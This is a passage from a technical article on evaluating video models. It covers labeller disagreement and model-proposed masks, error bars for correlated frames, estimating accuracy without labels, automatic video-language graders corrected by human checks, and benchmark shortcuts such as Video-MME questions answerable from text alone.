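When labellers repeated the work on 50 TAO videos, only 57% of their 310 tracks matched an original one with an overlap above 0.75. Dave and colleagues interpret this as a sign of diversity, because labellers weren't supposed to cover everything and didn't all choose the same objects. It also shows how much the test depends on who labels it. The matching tracks overlapped by 0.93 on average, but that average excludes every track below the 0.75 threshold. Labellers gave 93% of the matching objects the same class as before.

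TAO is also a poor guide to the worst casual video, because its makers removed grainy videos and those with a lot of camera movement or cuts between shots.

UVO's labellers outlined every object without naming it, leaving out only background such as grass, sky and walls. The test clips have 12.3 objects each on average, and a few have nearly 100. Because every object has a mask, a prediction that matches no mask is an error under the dataset's rules, so the definition of an object matters more. A barbell is a separate object from the person lifting it, but the person's shoes are not. A crowd that stays together can be one object, and reflections in mirrors don't count.

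Class-free labels can reveal failures that a fixed list of classes would hide. Wang and colleagues trained a segmentation model only on objects from COCO classes. Its average recall on UVO was 49.5 for objects from those classes and 8.9 for other objects. But UVO can't replace a dataset with class names, because its masks can't be used to test whether a model can tell a knife from a spoon.

Testers sometimes deal with incomplete labels by limiting which objects they score. *VideoSAM* (2024) uses BURST, a video segmentation dataset in which many objects have no label, and scores only labelled objects that stay in view for the whole video. This prevents some unfair penalties, but it leaves out objects that disappear and return, which are often the hardest to follow.

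### Masks that a model proposes and people correct

Even without naming the objects, outlining each one by hand would have been too slow for UVO's 108,000 test frames. Labellers therefore outlined objects by hand in one frame per second. A tracking model called STM used these outlines to predict outlines for the frames in between, working both forwards and backwards. Software combined the two sets of predictions, and people corrected the result. This took 11 minutes per frame, compared with 45 by hand. Starting from copies of the nearest hand-drawn outlines, instead of a model's predictions, took 30.7 minutes.

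Meta used a similar loop to build training data for its segmentation models SAM 2 and SAM 3. A model proposes masks, people correct them, and the corrected masks help train a better model, which proposes the next batch. For SAM 3, Meta also trained models to do some of the checking.

Having people correct masks proposed by a model can favour that model, since people correct the errors they notice and leave the rest. Suppose an object covers 1,000 pixels. Model A misses 50 pixels along its left edge, and model B misses 50 along its right edge, so both have an intersection over union of 0.95 with the true mask. If A proposes the mask and the labeller accepts it unchanged, A scores 1.00. B's mask shares 900 pixels with A's, and together they cover 1,000, so B scores 0.90 despite being equally accurate.

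Real and colleagues found that giving labellers a default box often saved no time, and warned that people might leave it unchanged because that was easier. They removed the defaults but didn't measure whether they had biased the labels. Drawing a mask from scratch takes much longer than drawing a box, so a proposed mask could save more time, but labellers are probably also more tempted to accept one that is nearly right.

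A model that helped label a dataset won't necessarily score high on it. On UVO, STM scored 74.1 for J and 79.5 for F, below its 79.2 and 84.3 on DAVIS 2017. Labellers used SAM 2 to help draw the masks for MOSEv2, yet its large version scored only 50.9 there. These results don't rule out a bias, because both models might have scored even lower against masks drawn from scratch.

To measure how much corrected labels favour the model that proposed them, a tester could have one group of people correct the model's proposals and another label the same frames without seeing them, then score several models against both sets of masks. If the proposing model scores 4 points higher on the corrected masks and the other models score 1 point higher on average, its advantage is about 3 points. A few hundred frames from different videos might be enough. Wang and colleagues compared the labelling methods by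 speed, which doesn't show how much the masks differed.

The problem can extend to models derived from the one that proposed the labels. In *Efficient-SAM2*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made SAM 2 run 1.68 times as fast and reported a loss of only 1% in accuracy on SA-V, a dataset that Meta released with SAM 2. They trained the new parts to reproduce the original model's internal features. To the extent that SA-V's masks began as SAM 2's proposals, the test partly measures how well the faster version imitates the original.

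### When labellers disagree

Voting works well when a question has one right answer and people make occasional, unrelated mistakes. If three people are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. But voting doesn't help if they all misunderstand the question in the same way. For example, all three may agree that a toy aeroplane is an aeroplane, and only a clearer question will fix that.

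Boxes and masks are harder to vote on, because two careful people will rarely draw exactly the same one. YouTube-BoundingBoxes had checkers vote on whether a finished box was acceptable. For UVO, three people checked whether each mask followed the same object through the clip, and labellers redrew any mask that didn't get a majority. Redrawing a mask takes more work than discarding it, but it keeps difficult objects in the test.

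In other cases, several answers are right. A frame may show both a dog and a person, or one labeller may write "jeep" where another writes "car". Choosing one label by vote would then count a correct answer as an error. Shankar and colleagues gave a classifier credit for any correct class in the frame. This makes guessing slightly easier, but that is a smaller problem than marking correct answers wrong. With 22 classes, a random guess is right 4.5% of the time if each frame has one correct class, and 6.8% if frames have 1.5 on average.

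Excluding an item makes sense when nobody can determine the correct label, for example because the object is too blurred to identify. YouTube-BoundingBoxes dropped any frame that the annotator marked "can't tell", and Deepfake-Eval-2024 dropped videos of unknown origin.

Excluded items tend to be hard, so removing them usually raises the score. Shankar and colleagues kept 1,109 of 1,314 anchors in ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and their best network's accuracy rose from 80.3% to 84.8%. If the first figure covers all 1,314 anchors, the network was right on only about 56% of those removed. Some of the removed anchors were blurred and others had wrong labels, so some of the network's correct predictions may have been counted as errors.

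A dataset's makers can limit this problem by publishing how many clips they excluded and why, and by releasing the individual votes. Suppose a model is right on 90% of 900 clear clips, and the makers excluded another 100. Its accuracy on all 1,000 is between 81% and 91%, depending on how many of the excluded clips it gets right. Neither the 90% nor this range is much use to someone whose own videos are as unclear as the excluded clips.

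### How much 20,000 frames are worth

Labelling more frames of the same video adds less information than labelling the same number of frames from different videos. Real and colleagues point out that frames of one video are largely redundant, so a larger dataset needs more videos as well as more frames. The formula for correlated clips from the same camera also applies to frames from the same video.

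Let ρ be the correlation between a model's results, right or wrong, on two frames of the same video. If σ² is the variance of a single result, the sum of m results has a variance of mσ² from the frames themselves plus m(m − 1)ρσ² from the correlations between them. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the video's average:

variance = (σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The first factor is the variance for m independent frames. The second, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect, which is how many times larger the variance is because the frames are correlated.

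If a test set has 1,000 videos with 20 labelled frames each and a within-video correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5, or 10.5. The 20,000 frames then carry about as much information as 20,000/10.5, or about 1,905, independent frames. For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,905), or about 0.9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 78.2% to 81.8%. Treating all 20,000 frames as independent would give a standard error of about 0.3 points and an interval of 79.4% to 80.6%, which is too narrow.

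The next table keeps the same 1,000 videos, accuracy and correlation but changes the number of frames.

| Frames per video | Frames to label | Equivalent independent frames | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,333 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 1,667 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 1,905 | 0.92 |
| 300 | 300,000 | 1,993 | 0.90 |

Labelling every frame of these videos would provide no more information than labelling 2,000 independent frames. A tester who wants a precise average should therefore label a few frames in each of many videos. Someone testing a tracker still needs long labelled sequences, because one frame per video can't show whether the tracker lost the object.

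Testers can calculate the error bar without guessing ρ. If every video has the same number of frames, they can divide the standard deviation of the model's per-video accuracies by the square root of the number of videos. If the frame counts differ, they can draw whole videos at random, with repeats, until they have as many as in the original set, then recalculate the accuracy. After they do this a few thousand times, the spread of the results gives the error bar.

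To compare two models on the same videos, testers should first calculate the difference in accuracy on each video, then use the spread of those differences to estimate the uncertainty in the average difference. Both models usually do worse on the hard videos, so the difference between them can be measured more precisely than either score. A lead of one point could be convincing even if each model's own confidence interval extends almost two points in either direction.

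Shankar and colleagues avoided much of the problem by using one anchor per video. Their best network reached 92.9% accuracy on YTBB-Robust anchors, with a 95% interval of 91.6% to 93.9% in the main results. The full results list a wider interval for the same figure, 91.2% to 94.3%, apparently because the calculation used the other test set's 1,109 anchors instead of YTBB-Robust's 2,030.

Different videos can also be related. One person may upload 50 clips of the same dog in the same garden, and a model that fails on one will probably fail on others. When Dave and colleagues divided TAO into training, validation and test sets, they kept all the YouTube and Flickr videos from one uploader in the same set. If a test set contains many videos from a few uploaders, the tester should also calculate error bars by resampling uploaders instead of videos.

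## Estimating accuracy without labels

Even with a good sampling plan, people can label only a tiny part of what a deployed model processes. A doorbell company might record more clips in a day than its staff could check in a year, and the footage changes with the season and with every new camera. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate accuracy from unlabelled data. Some methods use no new labels, and others combine a few human labels with a large amount of automatic scoring.

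### Why no method works for every shift

Suppose a doorbell model classifies each clip as "visitor" or "no visitor". In the labelled test set, half the clips show a visitor. The model classifies 70% of those and 90% of the rest correctly, so its accuracy is 80%, and it predicts "no visitor" for 60% of all clips. On new, unlabelled clips, it predicts "no visitor" 84% of the time.

Visitors may have become rarer but look the same as before, which is label shift. In that case, 10% of the new clips show a visitor, and the model's accuracy is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 70, or 88%. Alternatively, the scenes may have changed while each answer is still right as often as before, 75% of the time for "no visitor" and 87.5% for "visitor". This is a simple case of covariate shift, and the accuracy is 0.84 × 75 + 0.16 × 87.5, or 77%. The clips and the model's answers are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough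 to determine whether the accuracy is 88% or 77%.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version of this. Even a tester who knows the labelled data and the new inputs perfectly can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on those inputs only if a further assumption determines how likely each label is for each input. This is because a method that worked for every classifier would reveal the labels. If two classifiers differed only on clips of people in fancy dress, for example, the difference in their accuracies would show which one labels those clips better.

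Assuming covariate shift is enough to estimate accuracy on new inputs only if the labelled data already contain inputs of the same kinds. Casual video often fails this condition because people film things that no test set includes.

### Using the model's confidence

Most classifiers output a probability for each class. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average of the highest probability for each clip, but many models are overconfident, especially on unfamiliar data. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method that Garg and colleagues propose, uses labelled data to set a cut-off instead:

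1. Run the model on labelled clips from the original source and measure its error rate.
2. Give each clip a confidence score, such as the highest class probability.
3. Choose the cut-off so that the share of clips below it equals the error rate.
4. Run the model on the new clips. The share below the same cut-off is the estimated error rate.

If the model is wrong on 10% of the labelled clips, the confidence cut-off is set just above the least confident 10% of those clips. If 30% of the new clips fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 70%.

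The model can be right on some clips below the cut-off and wrong on some above it. If it gets 100 of 1,000 labelled clips wrong, for example, the 100 clips below the cut-off might include 60 errors and 40 right answers, with the other 40 errors above it. The estimate stays accurate on new footage only if the number of right answers below the cut-off still matches the number of errors above it. If 300 of 1,000 new clips are below the cut-off, the estimated accuracy is 70%, but if the model is wrong on 250 of those and on 150 of the others, its true accuracy is 60%.

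Garg and colleagues compared ATC with average confidence and with a method that trains the same network twice from different random starting points and uses how often the two copies disagree as the estimated error rate. The table shows how far each estimate was from the true accuracy on average, in percentage points. The ATC results are for a version that scores confidence from all the class probabilities, after adjusting them to be more realistic.

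| Test images | Average confidence | Disagreement of two networks | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes, other image collections | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, synthetic corruption | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, familiar subtypes | 16.1 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
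| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC was the best of the three in every row, but an error of 11 or 18 points is too large for most decisions. These errors occurred when the test images showed new subtypes of a known class, such as when a model trained on some dog breeds is tested on others. New subtypes are common in posted video, so ATC may be least accurate when an owner most needs an estimate. Garg and colleagues also tested only still images and text, so their evidence is indirect for video.

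A tester can also learn from examples how a dataset's features relate to a model's accuracy. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, made many artificial test sets by rotating labelled images, replacing their backgrounds and resizing their objects. They knew the model's accuracy on each set, so they could train a second model to predict accuracy from image statistics. How accurate the predictions are depends on how closely the artificial changes resemble the real shift. Garg and colleagues found that a related method, fitted on familiar subtypes of living things, was off by 13.3 points on new subtypes, compared with 10.2 for ATC without any fitting.

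### Using agreement between models

Two models can be compared on any clip, labelled or not, by checking whether they give the same answer. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that changes in agreement often follow the same pattern as changes in accuracy. Their method needs several neural networks for the same task. For every pair, the tester measures the rate of agreement on the labelled data and on the new data, then plots one against the other and fits a straight line. If the points lie close to the line, the tester uses the same line to convert each model's accuracy on the labelled data into an estimate for the new data:

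Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + b

Here a and b are the slope and intercept of the line in the agreement plot, and Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, much as log-odds do. For CIFAR-10.1, a newer version of a well-known set of small photographs, a was 0.857 and b was −0.205. A model with 90% accuracy on the original photographs has a probit value of 1.28. The agreement line converts this to 0.89, or 81.4% accuracy. The line fitted to the models' true accuracies gives 80.6%, so the estimate is less than one percentage point too high.

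Unlike ATC, this method lets the tester check for trouble without labels. If the agreement points don't form a line, the accuracies probably don't either. But the estimate can be poor even when the agreement points do form a line. On CIFAR-10.2, another remake of the same dataset, the line explained 99.6% of the variation in agreement. For a model with 90% accuracy on the original photographs, it predicts 80.2% on the new ones, whereas the accuracy line gives 75.7%. Baek and colleagues state that the average error is at most 2 percentage points when the points form a line, but their results table lists 3.9 for CIFAR-10.2.

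Their test closest to casual video used photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in new places. Agreement did not follow a line on these photographs, and the estimates based on it were off by 5.0 points on average. ATC was off by 12.1 points and plain average confidence by 4.5, so the more elaborate methods had no advantage here.

A company with only one model can use copies saved at different stages of its training. Accuracy estimates from these copies were off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2, a remake of the ImageNet test set. The models must make somewhat different mistakes. If they all learned from the same footage to label a person in a wheelchair a "bicycle", they will agree on the new clips and all be wrong.

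*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by combining the predictions of the model under test with those of a large general-purpose model, giving more weight to whichever is more confident. It then measures how often the tested model agrees with the combination. This helps only where the general-purpose model is right and the tested model is wrong.

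Object detectors need different signals, because their score also depends on where the boxes are. *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (2024) switches off random parts of a detector's internal features and measures how far the boxes move. Detectors with steadier boxes tended to have a higher mAP. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (2025) compares a detector's final boxes with the overlapping candidates it discarded. It uses artificially damaged images to learn how this comparison relates to accuracy. Both methods work on still images and do not use changes between frames.

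### Rules about what can happen in a video

Video allows a check that photographs don't, because real objects rarely vanish for a tenth of a second. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) describes short programs that flag implausible output. Three were tested on a detector trained on still photographs and run on street-camera video. One flags a vehicle that disappears and quickly comes back, another flags a vehicle that appears only for a moment, and the last flags three vehicle boxes that overlap heavily.

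The researchers checked 50 random flags from each rule by hand. The detector had made a mistake in 96% of the flagged disappearances, 88% of the brief appearances and all of the overlaps. Some of the mistakes were boxes in the top 6% by confidence, so a method that flags only low-confidence boxes would have missed them.

These percentages measure the precision of the flags, not the accuracy of the detector. If a rule raises 100 correct flags, the detector may have made 100 mistakes or 3,000. The flags are more useful for finding faults to fix. When Kang and colleagues trained the detector on 1,000 frames, most of them flagged for flickering, with automatically corrected boxes, its mAP on the street video rose from 34.4 to 49.9.

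A consistently wrong model passes all such rules. A detector that calls a parked van a "bus" in every frame doesn't flicker, and neither does one that never detects cyclists. The fragment error, a stability score from Zhang and Wang (2016), in *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking*, shows the problem clearly:

fragment error = average of f/(t − 1) over all objects

Here t is the number of frames in which an object is visible, and f is the number of times the detector switches between finding and missing it. If a cyclist is visible for 11 frames and the detector finds them in every other frame, it switches 10 times and the error is 1, the worst possible. A detector that misses the cyclist in all 11 frames has an error of 0. Zhang and Wang's full stability score, which also measures how much the boxes wobble, had a low correlation with accuracy on street and driving video.

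Similar scores exist for segmentation. *Spatio-Temporal Attention for Consistent Video Semantic Segmentation in Automated Driving* (2026) moves each frame's predicted labels along the estimated pixel motion and compares the result with the prediction for the next frame. It measures accuracy separately on labelled images. *HideAndSeg* (2025), which outlines octopuses in natural underwater video, had no labels to use, so it measured how much each mask overlapped with the previous one and counted new fragments. An octopus that suddenly changes shape could lower the overlap even if every mask were correct.

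*ReferEverything* (2024) reports that the makers of DAVIS stopped using their own stability score because it worked only for videos in which objects hardly change shape or pass behind other things. Frame-to-frame flicker is still worth monitoring, since a sudden rise can reveal a fault, but a low rate does not show that the labels are right.

### Choosing which clips people label

The simplest way to estimate accuracy under any type of shift is to have people label a random sample of the new clips. With 400 clips and an accuracy of 78%, the margin of error is about 4 points. Active testing is meant to give a smaller margin with the same number of labels by choosing clips the model is likely to get wrong.

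Counting the errors among those clips would make the model look worse than it is. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, correct for this by choosing clips at random with unequal chances and giving each result a weight:

estimated error = (1/M) · Σ vₘ · Lₘ

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1) · qₘ) − 1)

N is the number of clips available and M is the number that people will label. qₘ is the chance of drawing the clip chosen at step m, and Lₘ is 1 if the model is wrong on that clip and 0 if it is right. If all the remaining clips are equally likely to be drawn at each step, every weight is 1 and the formula gives the ordinary error rate. If people will label 100 of 1,000 clips, the first clip drawn has a weight of 0.40 if its chance of being drawn was three times the average, and 2.80 if its chance was a third of the average.

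The weights remove the bias on average, as long as every clip the model might get wrong has some chance of being drawn. But poorly chosen probabilities can make a single estimate very unreliable. If a tester gives clips that the model answers confidently a tenth of the average chance of being drawn, and the first clip drawn is a confident error, that clip has a weight of 9.1 and adds 9.1 percentage points to the estimated error.

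Kossen and colleagues advise against relying on the tested model's own confidence unless computing time is very limited. They use a separate model, or a group of models, to predict where the tested model will fail, and retrain this predictor as new labels arrive. Their image experiments used datasets of small still images, including Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100.

Using fewer labels may not reduce the work of labelling video. *FOCAL* (2023) recorded how long people took to label and check driving sequences. This time had a correlation of only 0.21 with the number of frames and 0.31 with the number of boxes. Labellers usually received whole sequences and used software to fill in the frames between those they labelled by hand. If an active testing method picked single frames from hundreds of videos, labellers could not fill in frames this way, and they might have to watch the surrounding seconds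 to understand each frame.

### Automatic graders

Testers increasingly use a video-language model to grade other models' output. The grader receives a video and an answer, sometimes with a reference answer, and returns a score or a pass/fail result. It can grade far more clips than people can, but its grades are pseudo-labels, like CROWD's boxes, so they measure agreement with another model.

Some models are far too generous as graders. In Liu and Zhang (2025), *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?*, several models graded answers to questions about short videos from 1 to 5. Video-LLaVA gave scores close to 4 in nearly every category, while GPT-4o gave one of the same models, LLaMA-VID, average scores between 1.77 and 2.48. Giving GPT-4o all the graders' reviews did not necessarily improve its verdicts, because the weak graders added noise.

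Liu and Zhang used verdicts from a debate, rather than human judgments, to check the graders. The debate was between text-only language models that had reference answers. GPT-4o came closest to the debate's verdicts, but a text-only version of GPT-4o was one of the debating models, so some of that agreement could reflect shared tendencies.

Newer graders are better than these, but recent studies still find many errors. *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge, from 12 frames of each video, whether a simulated robot had completed its task. GPT-5.4 matched the simulator's own record for 209 of 256 videos (82%). *PlaylistEval* (Islam and Song, 2026) tested 17 models on choosing the better of two answers about collections of video lasting around 100 hours. The best models chose correctly 75.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accuracy fell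 as the collections grew.

Distribution shift also affects graders. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a grader to judge whether real robots had completed their tasks. It had an AUC of 0.993 on new videos of a robot model it had trained on, but 0.890 on videos from unfamiliar laboratories and robots. The base model scored 0.900 on the unfamiliar videos, so the extra training did not help there. These are the developer's own figures.

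Many studies report that several graders agree with one another. This is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because graders that all accept the same false claim still count as agreeing. In *LF-VideoQA* (2026), three language models checked 27,875 claims in answers about films. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was between 0.71 and 0.78. The two GPT-5.6 models agreed with each other more than either did with Gemini.

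Automatic scorers can also rank models similarly while giving the same model very different scores. *CLIP-CC-Bench* (2026) used five scorers to compare 17 models' descriptions of video clips with reference descriptions. The scorers ranked the models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.96, but one gave Video-XL's descriptions 0.47 and another gave the same descriptions 0.73. Someone choosing between models could use any of the five scorers, but couldn't treat its scores as accuracies.

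### Correcting a grader with human checks

Prediction-powered inference combines an automatic grader's verdicts on many clips with human verdicts on a few. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed that the method gives valid margins of error without any assumption about how good the grader is. Suppose the grader passes 85% of a model's answers on 10,000 clips. People check the answers on another 400 clips, drawn at random from the same footage. The grader passes 86% of those and the people pass 78%, so the grader's pass rate is 8 points too high. The corrected estimate is 85 − 8, or 77%.

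The people's verdicts alone would have given 78%, so the grader hardly changes the estimate. But it can reduce the margin of error, by an amount that depends on how often its verdicts on individual clips differ from people's. An 8-point difference could mean that the grader wrongly passed 32 of the 400 answers and made no other mistakes, or that it wrongly passed 64 and wrongly failed 32.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that allows for a poor grader by giving its verdicts a weight, λ:

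estimate = H + λ · (G₁ − G₂)

H is the pass rate on the checked clips as judged by people, G₁ is the grader's pass rate on the unchecked clips, and G₂ is the grader's pass rate on the checked clips. With λ = 1, the estimate is 78 + (85 − 86), or 77%. With λ = 0, the grader has no effect. The next table gives the 95% margins for the example.

| Method | 32 wrong passes, no wrong fails | 64 wrong passes, 32 wrong fails |
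|---|---|---|
| People's verdicts only | ±4.1 points | ±4.1 points |
| Correction with λ = 1 | ±2.7 points | ±4.8 points |
| Correction with the best λ | ±2.7 points | ±4.0 points |

With the better grader, 400 human checks give an estimate about as precise as 870 checks without it. The worse grader makes the estimate less precise when its weight λ is 1, and even at the best weight, about 0.23, it saves almost no human checks. A grader that gives every answer the same score would save none. A tester should therefore measure how often the grader and people agree on the same clips before paying for 10,000 automatic verdicts.

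Angelopoulos and colleagues demonstrated the method on data from fields such as astronomy and ecology, not on video models. The mathematics doesn't depend on the type of data, but video makes two of its conditions harder to meet. The margins above assume independent clips, so a tester whose 400 clips come from 20 cameras must allow for correlation between clips from the same camera. The human verdicts must also be right, but people who skim a ten-minute video may miss the same brief event that the grader missed.

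The correction applies only to the footage the checked clips came from. If the grader overestimates accuracy by 8 points in summer and by 15 points in winter fog, using the summer correction in winter leaves the winter estimate 7 points too high. A company that wants an estimate for each season needs new human checks each season, though it can keep using the same grader.

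## Checking the test sets themselves

A test set can give a misleading score even after people have checked every label. A model may answer without using the video, or the clip may have been in its training data. Clips can disappear between studies, and a test set may show mostly one kind of place or person.

### Answers that don't depend on the video

If a question asks what a cook adds after the onions, and the options are garlic, a passport, a bicycle and snow, a model can answer correctly without seeing any of the video. Testers can find out how common such questions are by withholding some or all of the video and scoring the model again.

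In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked 115 English multiple-choice test sets using restricted inputs, which they call attacks. They used about 300 questions from most of the sets. A test set "breaks" if an attack scores within 5 percentage points of a reference model that receives 32 frames from across the video. The table counts each test set once, at the first stage where it breaks.

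| What the attacker receives | Test sets that break |
|---|---|
| Answer options only | 17 |
| Question and options | 13 |
| Other test questions with their answers | 5 |
| One frame, or a caption for each of 32 frames | 27 |
| 32 frames in random order, or a tenth of the video | 15 |
| No attack succeeds | 38 |

In ExAct, models choose the right expert comment on a filmed performance from five options. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly on 240 of 300 items when it was given only the options, without the video. In one item, the correct comment was the only one that used "participant" instead of "player" and the only one that gave no reason for its advice.

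A test set can also count as broken because it is too hard for the reference model. On HourVideo, guessing scores 20% and the reference model scores 24% with 32 frames, so guessing comes close enough to count as a successful attack. This doesn't show that HourVideo's questions give away their answers.

The attacker broke 34% of the test sets released in 2025 and 2026 before receiving any visual information, compared with 19% of older ones. Song and colleagues suspect that language models, which help write many recent questions, leave patterns in the wording. The comparison is rough because there are only 26 older test sets, of which the attacker broke five this way.

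Many test sets also repeat questions. In 63 of them, at least half the questions are near-duplicates of others. Repeated questions make ordinary margins of error too narrow, just as several frames from one video do. They also give extra weight to whatever they test.

### What captions can replace on Video-MME

Video-MME is a general test for video-language models, with 2,700 questions about 900 videos totalling 254 hours, according to *VLM2Vec-V2* (2025). Each question has four options. Song and colleagues report these scores on their sample:

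| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (random guess) | 25.0% |
| Question and options | 56.7% |
| One frame | 56.7% |
| Separate captions of 32 frames | 65.0% |
| One caption of the whole video | 70.7% |
| 32 frames | 80.0% |

For the 65.0% result, a captioning model described each frame in one short sentence, without seeing the question or the other frames. Claude Opus 5 then answered using the 32 sentences, arranged in frame order. For the 70.7% result, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote a single detailed description of the video from its frames. Song and colleagues don't count this as an attack because the description could include changes over time.

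It is unclear how much using separate captions lowers the score, because a second table gives 70.2% for 32 frames. The drop is 15 points by one table and 5 by the other. Neither table names the model, but the lower 32-frame score fits the study's other results for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The caption scores show that many answers need only information that fits into a sentence per frame. They don't show that the questions require no vision, because the captioning model had to look at the frames. The text-only score of 56.7% is more worrying because it is 32 points above guessing, more than half of the 55-point gap between guessing and the 80.0% score.

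A model that can guess well from text alone may still use the video when it is available. The study compared one model's answers with and without 32 frames on 289 Video-MME questions. The model answered 85 questions correctly only with the frames and 31 only without them. Frame order mattered less. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 66% with ordered frames, 64% with shuffled frames and 59% with only the first half of the video. Video-MME is not among the 38 test sets that withstood every attack.

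Song and colleagues conclude that a score is evidence of a capability only to the extent that it exceeds the score achievable with the strongest shortcut. Shortcuts raise some models' scores more than others. Given only the text, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 40% on Video-MME, 17 points below the best text-only result. A difference in general knowledge can therefore look like a difference in video understanding, and it could reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores.

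### How the makers redesigned Video-MME

*Video-MME-v2* (2026) introduces a replacement with 800 videos and 3,200 questions. Each question has eight options of similar length, which lowers the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 12.5%. At least one wrong option must fit part of the video but contradict a detail. The makers removed questions that Gemini-3-Pro could answer from text alone. Fifty reviewers who had not written the questions also checked them.

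The questions come in groups of four, with each group about one video. Some groups test one skill in different ways, and a model that gets N of the four right earns (N/4)² of the marks. Two right answers therefore earn a quarter of the marks instead of half. Other groups follow a chain of reasoning, and answers after the first mistake earn nothing.

Gemini-3-Pro got 66.1% of the questions right, but its group score was 49.4, compared with 90.7 for people. The makers interpret the fall from accuracy to group score as a lack of consistency. However, squaring lowers the score even when a model's errors are unrelated. If a model is right on each question with probability p, and its errors are independent, its expected score under the squared rule is:

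expected score = p · (1 + 3p)/4

The next table shows the result of applying this formula to each model's overall accuracy, alongside the model's published score on the groups that use the squared rule.

| Model | Accuracy | Score expected from independent errors | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.9% | 91.3 | 91.7 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 66.1% | 49.3 | 50.8 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 60.5% | 42.6 | 43.7 |
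| GPT-5 | 55.6% | 37.1 | 37.4 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 24.0% | 10.3 | 9.9 |

The match is close, though the accuracies cover all the groups, including the reasoning chains. For these models, the squared score adds little information beyond accuracy. It mostly spreads the scores out, and only models with nearly equal accuracy are likely to change rank. Gemini-3-Flash, for example, had higher accuracy than Doubao (61.1% against 60.5%) but a lower overall group score (42.5 against 43.3).

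The new questions are harder to guess than those in the original Video-MME. In Song and colleagues' audit, the text-only score was 29.3%, about 17 points above guessing, compared with 32 points above guessing for the original. A filter based on one model evidently leaves clues that other models can use, and the new version also failed to withstand every attack.

Subtitles can change the ranking as well. In *Video-MME-v2*, Qwen3-VL-30B had a slightly higher group score than InternVL3.5-30B with subtitles (16.8 to 16.6) but a much lower one without them (7.8 to 12.6). It's fair for models to read subtitles, since people use them too, but the scores without subtitles are a better guide for someone choosing a model for silent security footage.

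### When filtering goes too far

Removing every question that a model can answer by a shortcut also biases a test. Song and colleagues built their own test, also called Video-Index, from 840 questions that resisted the attacks. They screened these with two small Qwen models, and to keep a question, they required one of the models to also fail it when shown 32 frames in the correct order.

Random guessing would get 29.7% of these questions right on average, but the nine small open models scored between 9.4% and 19.0%. Their scores fell below chance because the filter had kept questions whose wrong options small models tend to choose. Claude Opus 5 scored 56.8% with the same kind of input. It had also checked the answers against the frames, which may have removed some questions it would have got wrong.

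The gap of more than 37 points between Claude and the best open model partly reflects how Song and colleagues chose the questions. They used Qwen3-VL-8B to help screen the questions, so they leave it out of their statistics on how well rankings agree. But other models of similar size may make similar mistakes. Human volunteers scored 55.0%, so the questions are hard for people too.

Video-MME-v2 ran a similar risk by using Gemini-3-Pro to test and revise draft questions. This could have lowered Gemini's score relative to other models' scores, although Gemini still came first.

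### Recognising the place instead of the action

An action recognition model can guess the action from the scene. A swimming pool suggests swimming, whatever the person is doing. *Mimetics* (Weinzaepfel and Rogez, 2019) measured this by using software to track the people in Kinetics clips, then either covering them with grey boxes or hiding everything outside those boxes. The table gives a convolutional network's accuracy on the 400 Kinetics actions.

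| Training clips | Original test clips | People hidden | Background hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.5% | 38.7% | 45.7% |
| People hidden | 65.7% | 63.9% | 41.8% |
| Background hidden | 65.8% | 45.7% | 65.3% |

The network trained without any visible people still recognised the action in 65.7% of the original clips. Hiding the people during training improved accuracy for some classes, including long jump, where it rose from 62% to 72%.

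These figures don't separate people from scenes perfectly. A moving grey box still shows where a person is and how fast they move, and a box around a skier contains skis and some snow. The 38.7% score may also understate how much the scene reveals, because the network's training data had no grey boxes.

Weinzaepfel and Rogez collected more than 700 clips of people miming 50 of the Kinetics actions to test whether models can recognize actions without the usual scene. In one clip, footballers pretend to bowl on a football pitch, and a network labeled it "shooting goal (soccer)". Convolutional networks did poorly on the mimed clips, while a small network that used features of body pose did surprisingly well by comparison. A model that scores highest on Kinetics may therefore do worse than a lower-scoring one when the scene is missing or misleading.

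Scene clues raise a model's score on ordinary clips, and whether that is a fault depends on the use. A model that associates snow with skiing can help someone sort holiday videos. A system meant to detect a person drowning in a pool can't rely on the pool, because it appears in every clip.

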